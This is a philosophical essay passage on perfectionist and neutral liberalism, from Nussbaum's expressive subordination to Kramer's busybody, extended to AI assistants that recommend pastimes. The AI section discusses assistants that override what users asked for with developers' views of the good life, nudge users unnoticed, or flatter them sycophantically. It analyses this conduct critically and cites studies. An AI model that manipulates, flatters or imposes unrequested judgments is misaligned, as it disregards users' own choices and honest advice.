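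Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher who accepts Rawls's political liberalism, argued that official approval can wrong people in this way in "Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism" (2011; second half published in Spanish as *Liberalismo Perfeccionista y Liberalismo Político*, 2017). She criticizes Raz and the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin. She explains in the opening pages, reproduced in *Perfectionist Liberalism* (2011), that liberals of this type base political principles on controversial doctrines about value and the good life. Raz combines the ideal of autonomy with moral pluralism, the doctrine that many incompatible ways of living are all morally good.

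Hardly any citizens hold this combination of beliefs. Some religions allow their members a good deal of autonomy, but few prize it as Raz does, and fewer still can agree that rival faiths are just as good. Many secular outlooks have the same difficulty. A utilitarian, for example, doesn't think that Kant's ethics is also true. Nussbaum compares Raz and Berlin with Rousseau, whose civil religion forbade citizens to hold that only their own faith was correct, and who would banish anyone who refused to comply. Raz would banish nobody, but his state would still declare every day that a view incompatible with these citizens' beliefs is the right one. Nussbaum reports that Raz, in a discussion at Chicago in 2008, said that the government could try to convert them to it. She says these citizens suffer "expressive subordination", which means that the state publicly ranks them below other people.

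### What an established church tells outsiders

Nussbaum regards expressive subordination as a form of religious establishment, even when the official doctrine is secular. Her main example is a very mild establishment that, as she tells it, Virginia considered in 1785. A tax would have supported the Anglican Church, but other citizens could have sent their payments to their own churches instead. Nobody would have had to fund a faith he rejected, but James Madison still opposed the plan. He thought that merely announcing that the Anglican Church was the state's church would rank citizens who ought to enter public life on equal terms.

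Two centuries later, in *Lynch v. Donnelly* (1984), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor of the US Supreme Court similarly argued that a government that endorses a religion tells people outside it that they are not full members of the political community, and its adherents that they are favoured members. For doubtful cases, Nussbaum borrows O'Connor's test of whether an objective observer who knew the history and context would see the policy as a public statement of approval or disapproval that marks some citizens as unequal.

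The theologian Nigel Biggar (2022) doubts that establishment has to have this effect. In *Anglican Establishment*, he argues that England's present arrangement respects religious freedom and is compatible with political equality. Many English Catholics, Jews and atheists do seem to live alongside the official church without feeling demoted. Nussbaum could answer that they have grown used to a slight, and that people can have unequal standing without minding it. But her test depends on context, so she cannot assume that the same words imply unequal standing in every country. The English case is also an imperfect test of bare approval, because bishops sit in the House of Lords, which gives the church some power as well as recognition.

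Nussbaum's account of second-class citizenship also seems to cover too many people. She says people are second-class citizens when the institutions governing their lives rest on a view they cannot in conscience accept. That describes the libertarian taxpayer whom Raz can cite against Dworkin. Nussbaum accepts that political liberalism has moral content and that the state may condemn slavery or the political subordination of women. Biggar reads her as ironically confirming that every state establishes some orthodoxy. Nussbaum has a good reply about slavery, since a state that affirms equality denies the slaveholder only his claim to be superior. That reply is less helpful with the libertarian, who also believes in equality and whose government tells him that he has misunderstood it. If he is still an equal citizen, official disagreement alone does not lower a person's standing.

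The political theorist Susan Moller Okin thought that most religions were sexist at their core, and that a state should try to persuade people that women are equal in every part of life, not only as citizens. Nussbaum considers this the best argument against her kind of liberalism, which refuses to take sides on such questions. She concedes that a state that confines itself to political equality will probably undermine degrading stereotypes more slowly than Okin's would, but she holds that the state has no business pronouncing on the afterlife or on who may be a priest.

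### Respect for people and for their beliefs

Nussbaum insists that the state owes respect to persons, whatever it thinks of their doctrines. She therefore rejects Rawls's requirement that a reasonable doctrine be fairly coherent and open to evidence. A state that applied this standard would look down on citizens who believe in astrology. It might also have to look down on many Christians, since some theologians teach that the Trinity is meant to defeat human reason. In her view, a doctrine is reasonable if it includes a serious commitment to equal respect, and the state should not ask whether its followers hold it because of argument, authority or faith.

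In *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, Wall replies that an adequate account of respect for persons must consider how people form and support their beliefs. He concludes that Rawls was right to include such epistemic elements, and that perfectionists can also offer an attractive account of respect. A perfectionist might say that we respect someone as a thinker partly by telling him frankly when we believe he is mistaken. Friends often do this when they disagree about opera, and a friend who gets only polite agreement has more reason to feel slighted than one who is told he is wrong.

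Nussbaum accepts that citizens may criticise one another's religions as rudely as they like, but she objects when an official does it. Officials sometimes have to contradict citizens, as when a state school teaches the age of the Earth to some pupils who have learned otherwise at home. Nussbaum allows teachers to recommend evidence and argument as part of science, or for settling public questions. She forbids them only to tell pupils to live by reason and not by faith. So an official may imply that a citizen's belief is false if a public task requires it and the official does not also judge how the citizen lives.

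The mayor's speech about opera is harder to defend on those terms, because no public task requires it. But a music teacher also goes beyond her task when she tells her class that music will make their lives better, and hardly any parent would think she had lowered the status of the children who prefer football.

### Praise for one good at a time

Nussbaum argues against states that base their principles on a whole doctrine of life, which moderate perfectionists such as Chan don't want either. But she also says that equal respect requires the state not to rank ways of life at all, and that could apply to them. Whether the mayor ranks anyone depends largely on what she says. She can say that opera is worth an evening and think the same of wrestling, but she would be ranking people if she said that opera lovers live better than wrestling lovers. A wrestling fan could take offence at that without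 holding any theory of establishment.

Suppose the mayor praises a religious life just as mildly, saying that Sunday worship enriches people's lives. An atheist may hear more in this than the fan hears in the remark about opera. For most worshippers, the value of worship depends on whether there is a God, so the mayor seems to have taken sides on a question that shapes the atheist's whole outlook. Religion has also often determined who could vote, hold office or marry whom, so people have reason to listen carefully when officials express a preference about it. Opera has little history of that kind. The atheist can still join the mayor in thanking nuns for running a hospice, because he can admire their nursing without accepting their reasons for it.

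The difference is not always so great. A man whose grandfather built the wrestling hall, and who has spent his life running it, may care more about wrestling than his neighbour cares about a church she visits at Christmas. Taste can also be a sign of class. Suppose the council gives twelve civic honours a year, and over ten years 90 of the 120 go to classical musicians and none to anyone from the wrestling hall. No single award insults the wrestlers, since each musician may have deserved the honour. But O'Connor's observer, who knows the town's history, could reasonably conclude that the council thinks of opera-goers as its sort of people.

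Piecemeal praise can therefore carry the message that Nussbaum fears, but the council can correct it by honouring a wrestler. It could not correct an endorsement of Christianity by endorsing Islam the next year because, as Mang argued, such religions contradict each other. A perfectionist can also accept the complaint about the honours. If the council overlooks skill and courage in the wrestling hall, the perfectionist can say that it has misjudged what is valuable and should judge better, while Nussbaum would want it to stop judging.

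### The busybody's fudge

In *Liberalism with Excellence* (2017), Matthew Kramer objects to the kind of state that would want to improve its citizens, whereas Nussbaum is concerned with how the state's message affects the citizens who hear it. Kramer had earlier argued that torture is always wrong partly because of what it makes of the torturer, since it would be wrong to torture even a victim who could not feel pain. Similarly, he thinks a state's efforts to refine its citizens are always wrong, even when they disrespect no citizen.

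Kramer's main comparison, which Tahzib quotes, is with a village busybody who hands out "boxes of delicious homemade fudge" to inspire her neighbours to lead proper lives. Kramer says she has a "quidnunc mentality", from an old word for a gossip. Nobody has to eat the fudge or change their ways, but Kramer still finds two faults in her. She aggrandises herself by assuming that her neighbours' private habits are her concern, and she abases herself by making her contentment depend on whether they respond.

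Kramer attributes both faults to the state. A government that wants its citizens to have better tastes exceeds its responsibilities and makes its own success depend on choices that are none of its business. He asks which outlook would make the most sense of the policy, much as a court works out a statute's purpose without knowing what legislators privately thought. A kind and modest mayor can therefore carry out a busybody's policy. Kramer's charge differs from Turner's worry about officials who hold the public in contempt.

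Some official praise is not open to the charge of insult. A mayor who congratulates a soprano on winning a prize may want nothing from anyone else. Kramer also allows the state to provide information and maintain fair conditions for people to make their own decisions, so the mayor can announce what is on at the opera house. He objects when she speaks in order to improve wrestling fans.

### Two reasons for the same cheap ticket

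Kramer nevertheless wants the state to subsidise opera tickets. In *Arts, Excellence, and Warranted Self-Respect* he contrasts two reasons for doing so. "Edificatory" perfectionists, among whom he counts Raz and Wall, want cheap tickets so that audiences will become more cultivated. Kramer, an "aspirational" perfectionist, wants people to come so that the art will survive. Without the subsidy or enough private money to keep seats affordable, audiences might shrink until most performances were no longer viable. Composers and singers would lose their livelihoods and the chance to try out their ideas, and fewer of them would achieve anything outstanding.

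Kramer cares about outstanding achievements because he thinks they help to justify the self-respect of everyone in the society. He points out that people often take pride in things they did not do. Supporters who have never been to a match are proud of their team, and residents of York who are not religious feel better about themselves for living near the Minster. Kramer recognises that these examples do not show that such pride is justified, so he considers whether it means taking credit for other people's work or making up for one's own inadequacy. He admits that some proud people deceive themselves about the credit they deserve, but he does not think such pride has to involve self-deception.

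Kramer's claim goes further than the examples, because he holds that a society must be excellent for its members to be justified in having a high degree of self-respect, though this is not sufficient, since their own conduct matters too. It is hard to see why a good nurse in an undistinguished country should have less reason to respect herself than a good nurse in Vienna. Even if Kramer is right, his argument shares a weakness with Raz's argument about adequate options. A society can excel in many ways, so the argument supports having some great achievements, but not necessarily opera.

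Two councils could thus sell the same £60 seat for £15, and Kramer would condemn one and approve of the other because their aims differ. He adds that the aim of refining the audience taints a policy even when the government has other aims. He accepts greater refinement as a welcome by-product, but not as part of the justification.

Outsiders could detect the difference between the two aims, because the councils would act differently in other cases. Suppose opera lovers from the next town offer to fill every empty seat. The aspirational council has its audience and can stop worrying about the wrestling fans, whereas the edificatory council has failed, because its own residents are still at home. Or suppose each council has £100,000 left over. The first might commission a new work, and the second might pay for coaches to bring in people who have never heard an opera. To measure success, the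 first would listen to the singing and the second would survey the audience.

So the aims are real, but it is less clear that they can make one subsidy permissible and the other wrong. Tahzib suggests, as Cornell did about paternalism, that a bad motive may show a flawed character without making the act wrong. Kramer's method of interpretation also gives no clear answer when both aims explain the policy equally well, as they do if we know only the ticket price.

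The subsidy Kramer defends appears to share one of the busybody's faults. By his account, its first aim is to get people to attend by making seats cheaper. If they stay at home, the artists have no audience and the policy fails, so the aspirational state also depends on private choices. Kramer can reply that this state wants an audience for the sake of the art, not to change anyone's character. That answers the charge of meddling in people's tastes, but it does not remove the dependence that he called self-abasement.

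Kramer's view would not satisfy Nussbaum either, since a council cannot fund opera for its excellence without judging that opera is excellent. Tahzib thinks the view belongs with neutrality, because neutralists such as Dworkin have also defended arts funding, but that judgment is not neutral. The wrestling fan might even prefer the edificatory council, which thinks he would enjoy *Fidelio*, to one that tells him his self-respect depends partly on other people's achievements in opera.

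### Whether improvement is the state's business

Tahzib's main reply, in his 2019 thesis, is that Kramer assumes what he has to prove. The busybody is at fault because her neighbours' habits are none of her business. Raz and Wall think that governments have duties to help their citizens live well, and if they are right, the citizens' lives are the government's business. Tahzib suggests that a perfectionist state is more like a local magistrate, whose job requires her to concern herself with how people behave. A council that funds opera has a mandate from the voters, which the busybody lacks. Paul Billingham and Anthony Taylor made the same point about duties in The American Journal of Jurisprudence's *Symposium on Matthew Kramer’s Liberalism with Excellence* (2018).

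If there is such a duty, the charge of self-abasement is also no longer convincing. Tahzib argues that a state that promotes good lives is no more abased than a neutral state that pursues justice and security. A government that wants less burglary depends on what potential burglars decide to do, and nobody thinks this demeans it. So depending on other people's choices is not in itself demeaning, and Kramer needs a separate argument that the choice between opera and wrestling is outside the state's proper concern.

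In written comments to Tahzib, Kramer offered one, based on Shakespeare's image of an eagle that lets little birds sing. He measures a government's ethical strength by what it can safely ignore once it has prevented harm and maintained society's infrastructure, and he thinks citizens' self-respect depends partly on living under a government with that strength. Tahzib asks what the government is supposed to be safe from. If Kramer means the collapse of society, states can safely ignore a great deal of injustice too. If he means a threat to important values, perfectionists will answer that human flourishing is one of those values. If he means harm to others, what counts as harm depends on what people owe one another. A father who does not feed his own children harms them, but he does not harm a stranger's children by failing to feed them, because he has no duty to do so. Kramer would therefore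 need to settle whether the state has a duty to help people flourish before he could say that neglecting their flourishing harms nobody.

Kramer also argues that a perfectionist who turns autonomy into a requirement of justice has stopped being a perfectionist and has only added an item to Rawls's list of the goods that justice distributes, or perhaps restated Rawls's theory. Tahzib answers that perfectionists such as Wall start from what makes a life flourish, and want the state to promote the appreciation of art and discourage drug use even where autonomy is not at stake. Rawls's principles were not designed to do that. This is a good answer, but it makes the duty harder to establish, because a person can agree that the state owes citizens the conditions of autonomy and deny that it owes them an appreciation of art.

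Tahzib does not claim to have answered every objection to perfectionist policies, and he thinks Kramer was right to examine the state's attitude as well as its treatment of citizens. He suggests that the attitude behind perfectionism may be benevolence, the kind Martin Luther King described when he said that nobody can be what he ought to be until others are too. The attitude behind neutrality might then be closer to Scrooge's indifference. But a neighbour can be benevolent and still be a busybody, as the woman with the fudge probably is.

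Much depends on what the duty would require. Several of the passages Tahzib quotes from Raz and Wall concern conditions and opportunities. A council can fulfil a duty to provide those by keeping the opera house open, even if the wrestling fan never goes in. A duty to change his tastes would be more demanding, and Kramer's objection still has some force against it. The mayor may say in public that she loves opera, and may hope that others will come to love it. But if she surveys wrestling fans every year to find out whether their tastes have improved, they can fairly object that this is none of her business, even if the survey is polite.

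## AI assistants that recommend some pursuits over others, 2024 to 2026

An AI assistant can recommend the piano over video games without raising a tax, changing a price or closing an option. It can also reach far more people than a council can. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) say in *Positive Alignment* that more than a billion people use chatbots and similar systems each month. The researchers, who come from universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want developers to build AI that helps people flourish as well as avoiding harm.

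An assistant might recommend a choir to a woman who asks how to spend her free evenings. It might also urge a man to learn the piano when he asks how to get past a difficult level of a video game. A company could make such urging the default for all its users, and a government could supply the same assistant in schools and job centres. Quong, Nussbaum and Kramer were writing about states. AI researchers have discussed paternalism, nudging and neutrality, but they seem not to have applied these philosophers' tests to assistants like this, so the verdicts on these cases are mostly inferences.

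### Advice that someone asked for

The woman has the weakest complaint because, unlike the wrestling fan, she asked for a judgment about how to spend her time. Laukkonen and colleagues compare assistants with lawyers and doctors, whose clients hope to benefit from better judgment than their own but keep the final choice. If the assistant suggests a choir because she said she misses singing, nobody has to think she runs her life badly, so the advice is not paternalistic in Quong's sense.

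But her request for ideas about how to spend her evenings doesn't justify every recommendation. Suppose she says she would like to see more films, and the assistant steers her towards the choir because its developers think people already watch too many. The assistant is then following the developers' plan for improving her evenings instead of giving her the ideas she asked for.

The man asked for help with a game. If the assistant gives him a speech about the piano because its designers expect him to waste his evening, the speech fits Quong's definition. The definition depends only on the motive, so the speech still fits if the assistant then explains how to pass the level.

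The verdict changes if the man has said he wants to learn the piano and has asked the assistant to interrupt him when he plays games instead. The assistant is then acting on his own low opinion of his willpower. Laukkonen and colleagues call this "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their deeper goals. They contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces the goals.

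Consent of this kind can weaken. The paper recommends training models to resist users' short-term preferences, when needed, if these conflict with the users' stated long-term goals. But the man's remark about the piano in January gives an assistant little authority to lecture him in June, and it has even less if it only inferred the goal from his conversations. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an assistant may resist a person's stated wishes for the sake of "implied or longer-term flourishing", but do not answer. Quong would presumably want a stronger reason than one evening of gaming, such as a danger to the man's health.

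It is also hard to say whose low opinion the speech expresses. A language model may not hold opinions about anyone, and its training may have led it to favor the piano without any employee deciding that it should. Kramer's method of asking which outlook makes the most sense of a policy helps here. If the redirection makes sense only if users are seen as squandering their time, the company is answerable for that outlook once it has noticed the pattern and kept it. If a seller of piano lessons is paying for the recommendation, however, it isn't paternalistic, because the company isn't trying to benefit the man, though he might reasonably think it worse than paternalism.

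### How people react to help they did not request

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the case of the man and the piano, but several tested similar cases. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help, and others read that they were offered help without asking. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and the researchers combined the ratings into a score for threat to the self.

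| Helper | Threat when the worker asked | Threat when the worker did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Unrequested help was more threatening from either source. But requesting help made much less difference with ChatGPT, because people found its help somewhat threatening even when they had asked for it. In a second experiment, with 571 workers, the threat score for an AI tool's help was 2.47 when workers requested it, 2.93 when the tool offered it and waited for permission, and 2.84 when the tool produced a draft unasked. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant, so asking permission did not measurably reduce the threat. An assistant that ends its speech about the piano with "or shall we carry on with the game?" may therefore still annoy the man.

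These participants were imagining a task on which colleagues would judge them, and the helper offered to assist with what they were already doing. Doubts about someone's competence at work may hurt more than doubts about his hobbies, so the results could overstate the man's irritation at the speech about the piano. They could as easily understate it, because the speech rejects his aim as well as questioning his skill.

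Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, studied chatbots that correct people's plans. The 158 participants played characters who had resolved to change a habit, for example to eat more healthily, but then told a chatbot that they meant to do the opposite. It replied with a blunt instruction, a polite suggestion, or a message that let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself. On a scale from 1 to 7, the perceived threat to freedom averaged 2.75 for the blunt replies, 2.00 for the polite ones and 2.83 for the slips. This measure included whether the message "tried to manipulate me". Participants also found the polite replies the most persuasive, at 3.44 against 2.62 for the blunt ones.

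All the threat scores were below the midpoint of the scale, so most people did not see even blunt correction as a serious intrusion. But the characters had already adopted the goal, which makes them more like the man who asked for reminders than the man who only wanted to play. The study also did not include a chatbot that gave no advice, so it compares styles of correction but does not show how people react to correction itself. The politeness result also raises a problem for judging an assistant by its users' complaints. A polite speech about the piano is as paternalistic as a rude one on Quong's definition, because the motive is the same, but the polite speech is likely to meet less resistance and change how more people spend their evenings.

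People often act on what assistants tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 British residents to 20-minute conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, careers or relationships, and two to three weeks later 75.6 per cent of them said they had followed its advice. A control group talked about hobbies with a chatbot not instructed to advise them, and 59.5 per cent of that group also reported following advice. The personal advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the chat about hobbies. This matters for paternalism because the usual excuse for overriding someone's judgment is that they will be better off.

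People don't follow advice blindly, however. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. It also cites research showing that advice from several models was more sycophantic than advice from people. If so, an assistant is currently more likely to tell the man that his gaming is time well spent than to suggest he take up the piano. Flattering him doesn't impose a view of the good life on him, but it hardly treats him as someone who can handle another opinion.

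### Steering without removing an option

An assistant does not tax the man, so it would meet Nozick's test for manipulation only if it worsened his options in some other way. An assistant that argues for the piano and then helps with the game leaves his options much as they were. If it gives him worse help with games than it could, to make gaming less attractive, it has worsened his options and probably meets the test. That would depend on whether he was entitled to full help, and a subscriber who has paid for a general assistant has a better claim to it than someone using a free service.

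But an assistant can steer people in ways Nozick's test misses. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, discusses nudges, which change what people do without changing the options objectively available to them. When he is in a hurry, he orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, as he would if he stopped to think. A large sign on the delivery app about today's most popular dishes might make him worry about missing out and choose for a reason he would reject on reflection. The decision would then be less his own, even though every dish is still on the menu.

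Koralus therefore asks whether a person would keep a judgment after considering further questions that bear on it. Someone else can raise such a question and still leave the judgment to that person. Asking the man "You once said you wanted to play music. Do you still?" may help him find out what he thinks, whereas telling him "Most people your age have given up games" plays on his embarrassment. Koralus wants assistants to resemble a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students have faced the main questions about a subject and doesn't mind if their answers differ from hers.

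This model is attractive, but it doesn't make the assistant neutral. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own view guides which questions she asks. A tutor who thinks games are a waste of time will ask gamers, but not pianists, to justify how they spend their evenings, and both groups may notice. To avoid favouring the piano, the assistant would have to question pianists as often as gamers, or wait until someone wanted to be questioned.

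The stakes are higher when assistants advise on a career or vocation. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that assistants can make some futures look desirable and reachable while making others less visible, and that people may feel no force. Ji draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a life, by confronting the choice and making it one's own, and drifting into one through inertia. A teenager who accepts the top suggestion on one list after another may drift into music school while believing that he chose it. Ji supports the argument with philosophical reasoning and example cases but does not measure how often this happens. Choosing to spend one evening gaming is not a decision of this kind, but several years of advice about how to spend evenings might add up to one.

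Steering by an assistant is also harder to detect than a council's decision to make opera tickets cheap. The council publishes its prices, so the wrestling fan can see what it favours and complain to his neighbours. Koralus points out that if everyone receives a different nudge, people have no shared experience to criticise. The man may never learn that the assistant recommends the piano to thousands of others, or that it encourages some users to play more games.

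### Whether an assistant could be neutral

A neutralist might want the assistant to take no side between pianos and games. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that an assistant cannot be neutral in politics. They take principles that philosophers developed for states and apply them to private developers. They argue that taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger, that moderate views between left and right are political positions too, and that neutrality affirms values such as tolerance. They also think nobody can verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and a decision-maker's intentions can't be fully known. Models also absorb biases, they say, from their training data and from the people who rate their answers.

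Neutralists can accept most of this because they promise neutrality of justification, not of effects. The arguments about inaction and the middle ground concern effects, since they are about which side a response helps. When discussing alternative views, Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for anyone who accepts that it rests on particular values, as political liberals do.

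Any list of suggestions for the woman's free evenings has to put something first, and the order may well influence her. If the assistant ranks activities by price, distance and the tastes she has described, it may help choirs at the expense of gaming clubs, but nobody has judged that singing is a better way to live. If it ranks them by how much they enrich a life, it breaches neutrality of justification, even if the list is the same.

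The point about intentions is more troublesome for neutralists, because a trained model's preference may have no reason behind it. The raters who help to train the model might reward answers that mention books and hiking, and the model might then favour them although nobody decided that it should. The company would not have breached neutrality of justification, because it would not have justified anything by the worth of hiking. Patten's neutrality of treatment would still be breached, since it does not depend on intentions. The company could test for the bias by asking the model the same question about how to spend an evening 10,000 times and counting the recommendations.

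Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, which a designer could adapt for recommending pastimes. The assistant might refuse to answer or offer only loosely related facts, but neither would be much use to someone deciding how to spend their free time. It might also set out a range of reasonable options, disclose its leaning when it gives an opinion, give everybody the same answer, or reflect each user's own leanings. The company might publish what it knows about the assistant's biases, or rival companies might offer assistants with different ones.

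Each method has a drawback. An assistant that reflected the man's tastes would not lecture him about the piano, but Fisher and colleagues warn that personalised systems may reinforce people's existing biases. Disclosure lets people choose an assistant that suits them, but Fisher and colleagues also cite evidence that biased models can influence users' political decisions even when users know about the bias. Setting out a range of options is probably the best answer to the woman's question, because she learns about the choir, the cinema and the gaming club and can decide for herself. The man has already decided, so he would find such a list tiresome.

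### One adviser for millions

Friends often recommend pursuits to each other, usually without wronging anyone. If a friend told the man that he would love the piano, he could argue, laugh or change the subject. Critics and churches give similar advice to very large audiences, and most neutralists leave them free to do so. A recommendation therefore isn't disrespectful just because many people hear it.

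The number of users does change the effects of advice. Suppose 50 million people ask an assistant about their free time in a year, and its default leads 2 per cent of them, a million people, to swap gaming for music. No friend could bring about a change that large, and no single user could see it. If each of them heard a good reason and found it convincing, it is difficult to say that the company disrespected any of them. The loss might fall on the gaming clubs that close and on people who would have enjoyed them. Koralus worries that a centrally controlled adviser will also slow down what people learn by trying different things. These are strong reasons against a uniform default, but they concern cultural variety rather than the standing of the person who receives the advice.

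Turner thought a distant state's paternalism less hurtful because it singles nobody out. An assistant that remembers the man's conversations can single him out, and can cite the eleven evenings he spent on the same game this month. That resembles the more offensive of Turner's two letters, the one about the recipient's own failings. The assistant knows what a friend would know about him but is not his friend, and it may work for a company he has otherwise never dealt with. Koralus asks whose agent an assistant is, and doubts that anyone would freely buy one that confronted them with warnings they disliked.

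Quong's argument about legitimacy does not apply to a company that recommends the piano, because the company claims no right to impose duties on its users, who can ignore the advice or cancel their subscriptions. Developers' language can obscure this. Anthropic calls the document that sets out the values of its assistant, Claude, a "constitution", and Lawfare describes how Anthropic frames the 84-page document as a legal and philosophical charter. The document is meant to govern how Claude behaves, and it doesn't oblige users to follow Claude's advice.

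Nussbaum's objection to official approval is also much weaker against a company, which cannot make anyone a second-class citizen by thinking little of his hobby. A user may still feel insulted, as he might by a snobbish critic. Kramer's complaint about the busybody applies more easily, since a company that tracks how many gamers it has persuaded to take up the piano seems open to the same charge. The company cannot use Tahzib's defence of the state, because it has no mandate from voters and nobody thinks it has a duty to make its customers flourish.

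Developers' documents try to respect autonomy and promote well-being at once. Anthropic's constitution lists both among more than a dozen values that Claude must weigh, in no particular order, according to another article in Lawfare, which criticizes these values as distinctively Western and individualist. The specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a research paper on training models to follow written principles, states more explicitly that a model should make risks clear and then respect the person's choice, because overriding it "usurps a choice" that belongs to the user.

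This leaves open who may decide what counts as flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues list individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates, and they think any centralised attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". They would rather let people choose among competing sets of values. For example, a parent could buy a home-schooling package from an educational charity, and someone else could pick one devoted to free speech. They also describe an experiment in which about a thousand demographically representative people helped draft principles for an Anthropic model, and suggest that future exercises ask directly about flourishing.

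"Inevitably" seems too strong. A company that occasionally suggests a walk, and lets users turn the suggestions off, is some way from authoritarianism. Even if users can choose among packages, many never will, so somebody has to set a default for them. A moderate perfectionist could base that default on judgments that hardly anyone disputes. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives this some support, observing that disagreement about well-being is relatively narrow and that most people accept some core elements of it. Nearly everyone might accept a default that encouraged company and sleep. But as with opera and wrestling, agreement on such goods does not show that the piano is better than a game that demands skill and concentration and that the man plays with his friends.

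### When the state supplies the assistant

When a government puts the same assistant in schools and job centres, the objections that did not apply to the company do apply. Taxes pay for the assistant, but the complaint about tax is not the main one. The state already runs the assistant to answer questions about benefits, so adding advice about pastimes, like the mayor's speech, costs almost nothing. Advice such as "The piano is a better use of your time" would fail Quong's test of public justification, though Rawls's narrower rule would probably let voters approve it.

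Whether an assistant's advice disrespects its user depends largely on who the user is. Quong does not apply his presumption against paternalism to young children, and a school assistant that encourages a seven-year-old to try the violin does no more than a music teacher does. But suppose an adult at a job centre asks about his housing benefit, and the assistant adds that he should spend less time gaming. He did not ask for this advice and cannot easily go elsewhere. Ji observes that when schools and welfare agencies use AI outputs in their decisions, those outputs can determine what options people have in practice. The man may reasonably wonder whether ignoring the advice will count against his claim. If he games less because of that worry, the advice has worked as a threat, even if nobody intended it as one.

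Whether the advice carries an official message depends partly on who can see it. The rest of the town does not see a private reply, so Nussbaum's observer might find no public statement in it that gamers live badly. But the government must also decide whether to publish the instructions that produce such replies. Laukkonen and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, think the legitimacy of government specifications depends on transparent objectives, accountability and real choice for users, as opposed to "silent paternalism". A neutralist can object either way, because with secret instructions the state steers citizens without telling them, and with published ones it officially ranks the piano above games.

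The government could avoid the dilemma by having the assistant recommend pursuits only when someone asks, and then offer a range. It would act much like a public library, whose staff will help a visitor find a book on the piano or a guide to a video game. A perfectionist might regret this, since the people who would gain most from a new interest may be the least likely to ask about one.

Governments can also decide what AI assistants promote without supplying the assistants themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues report that Chinese law requires generative AI systems to align with core socialist values as the Communist Party defines them. If a state ordered private companies to promote the piano in the same way, the man could still ignore the advice, but he could not escape it by switching companies. The law would require every assistant on the market to promote the state's view of how he should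 spend his evenings, and Quong's question about what gives the state that authority would apply to all of them.
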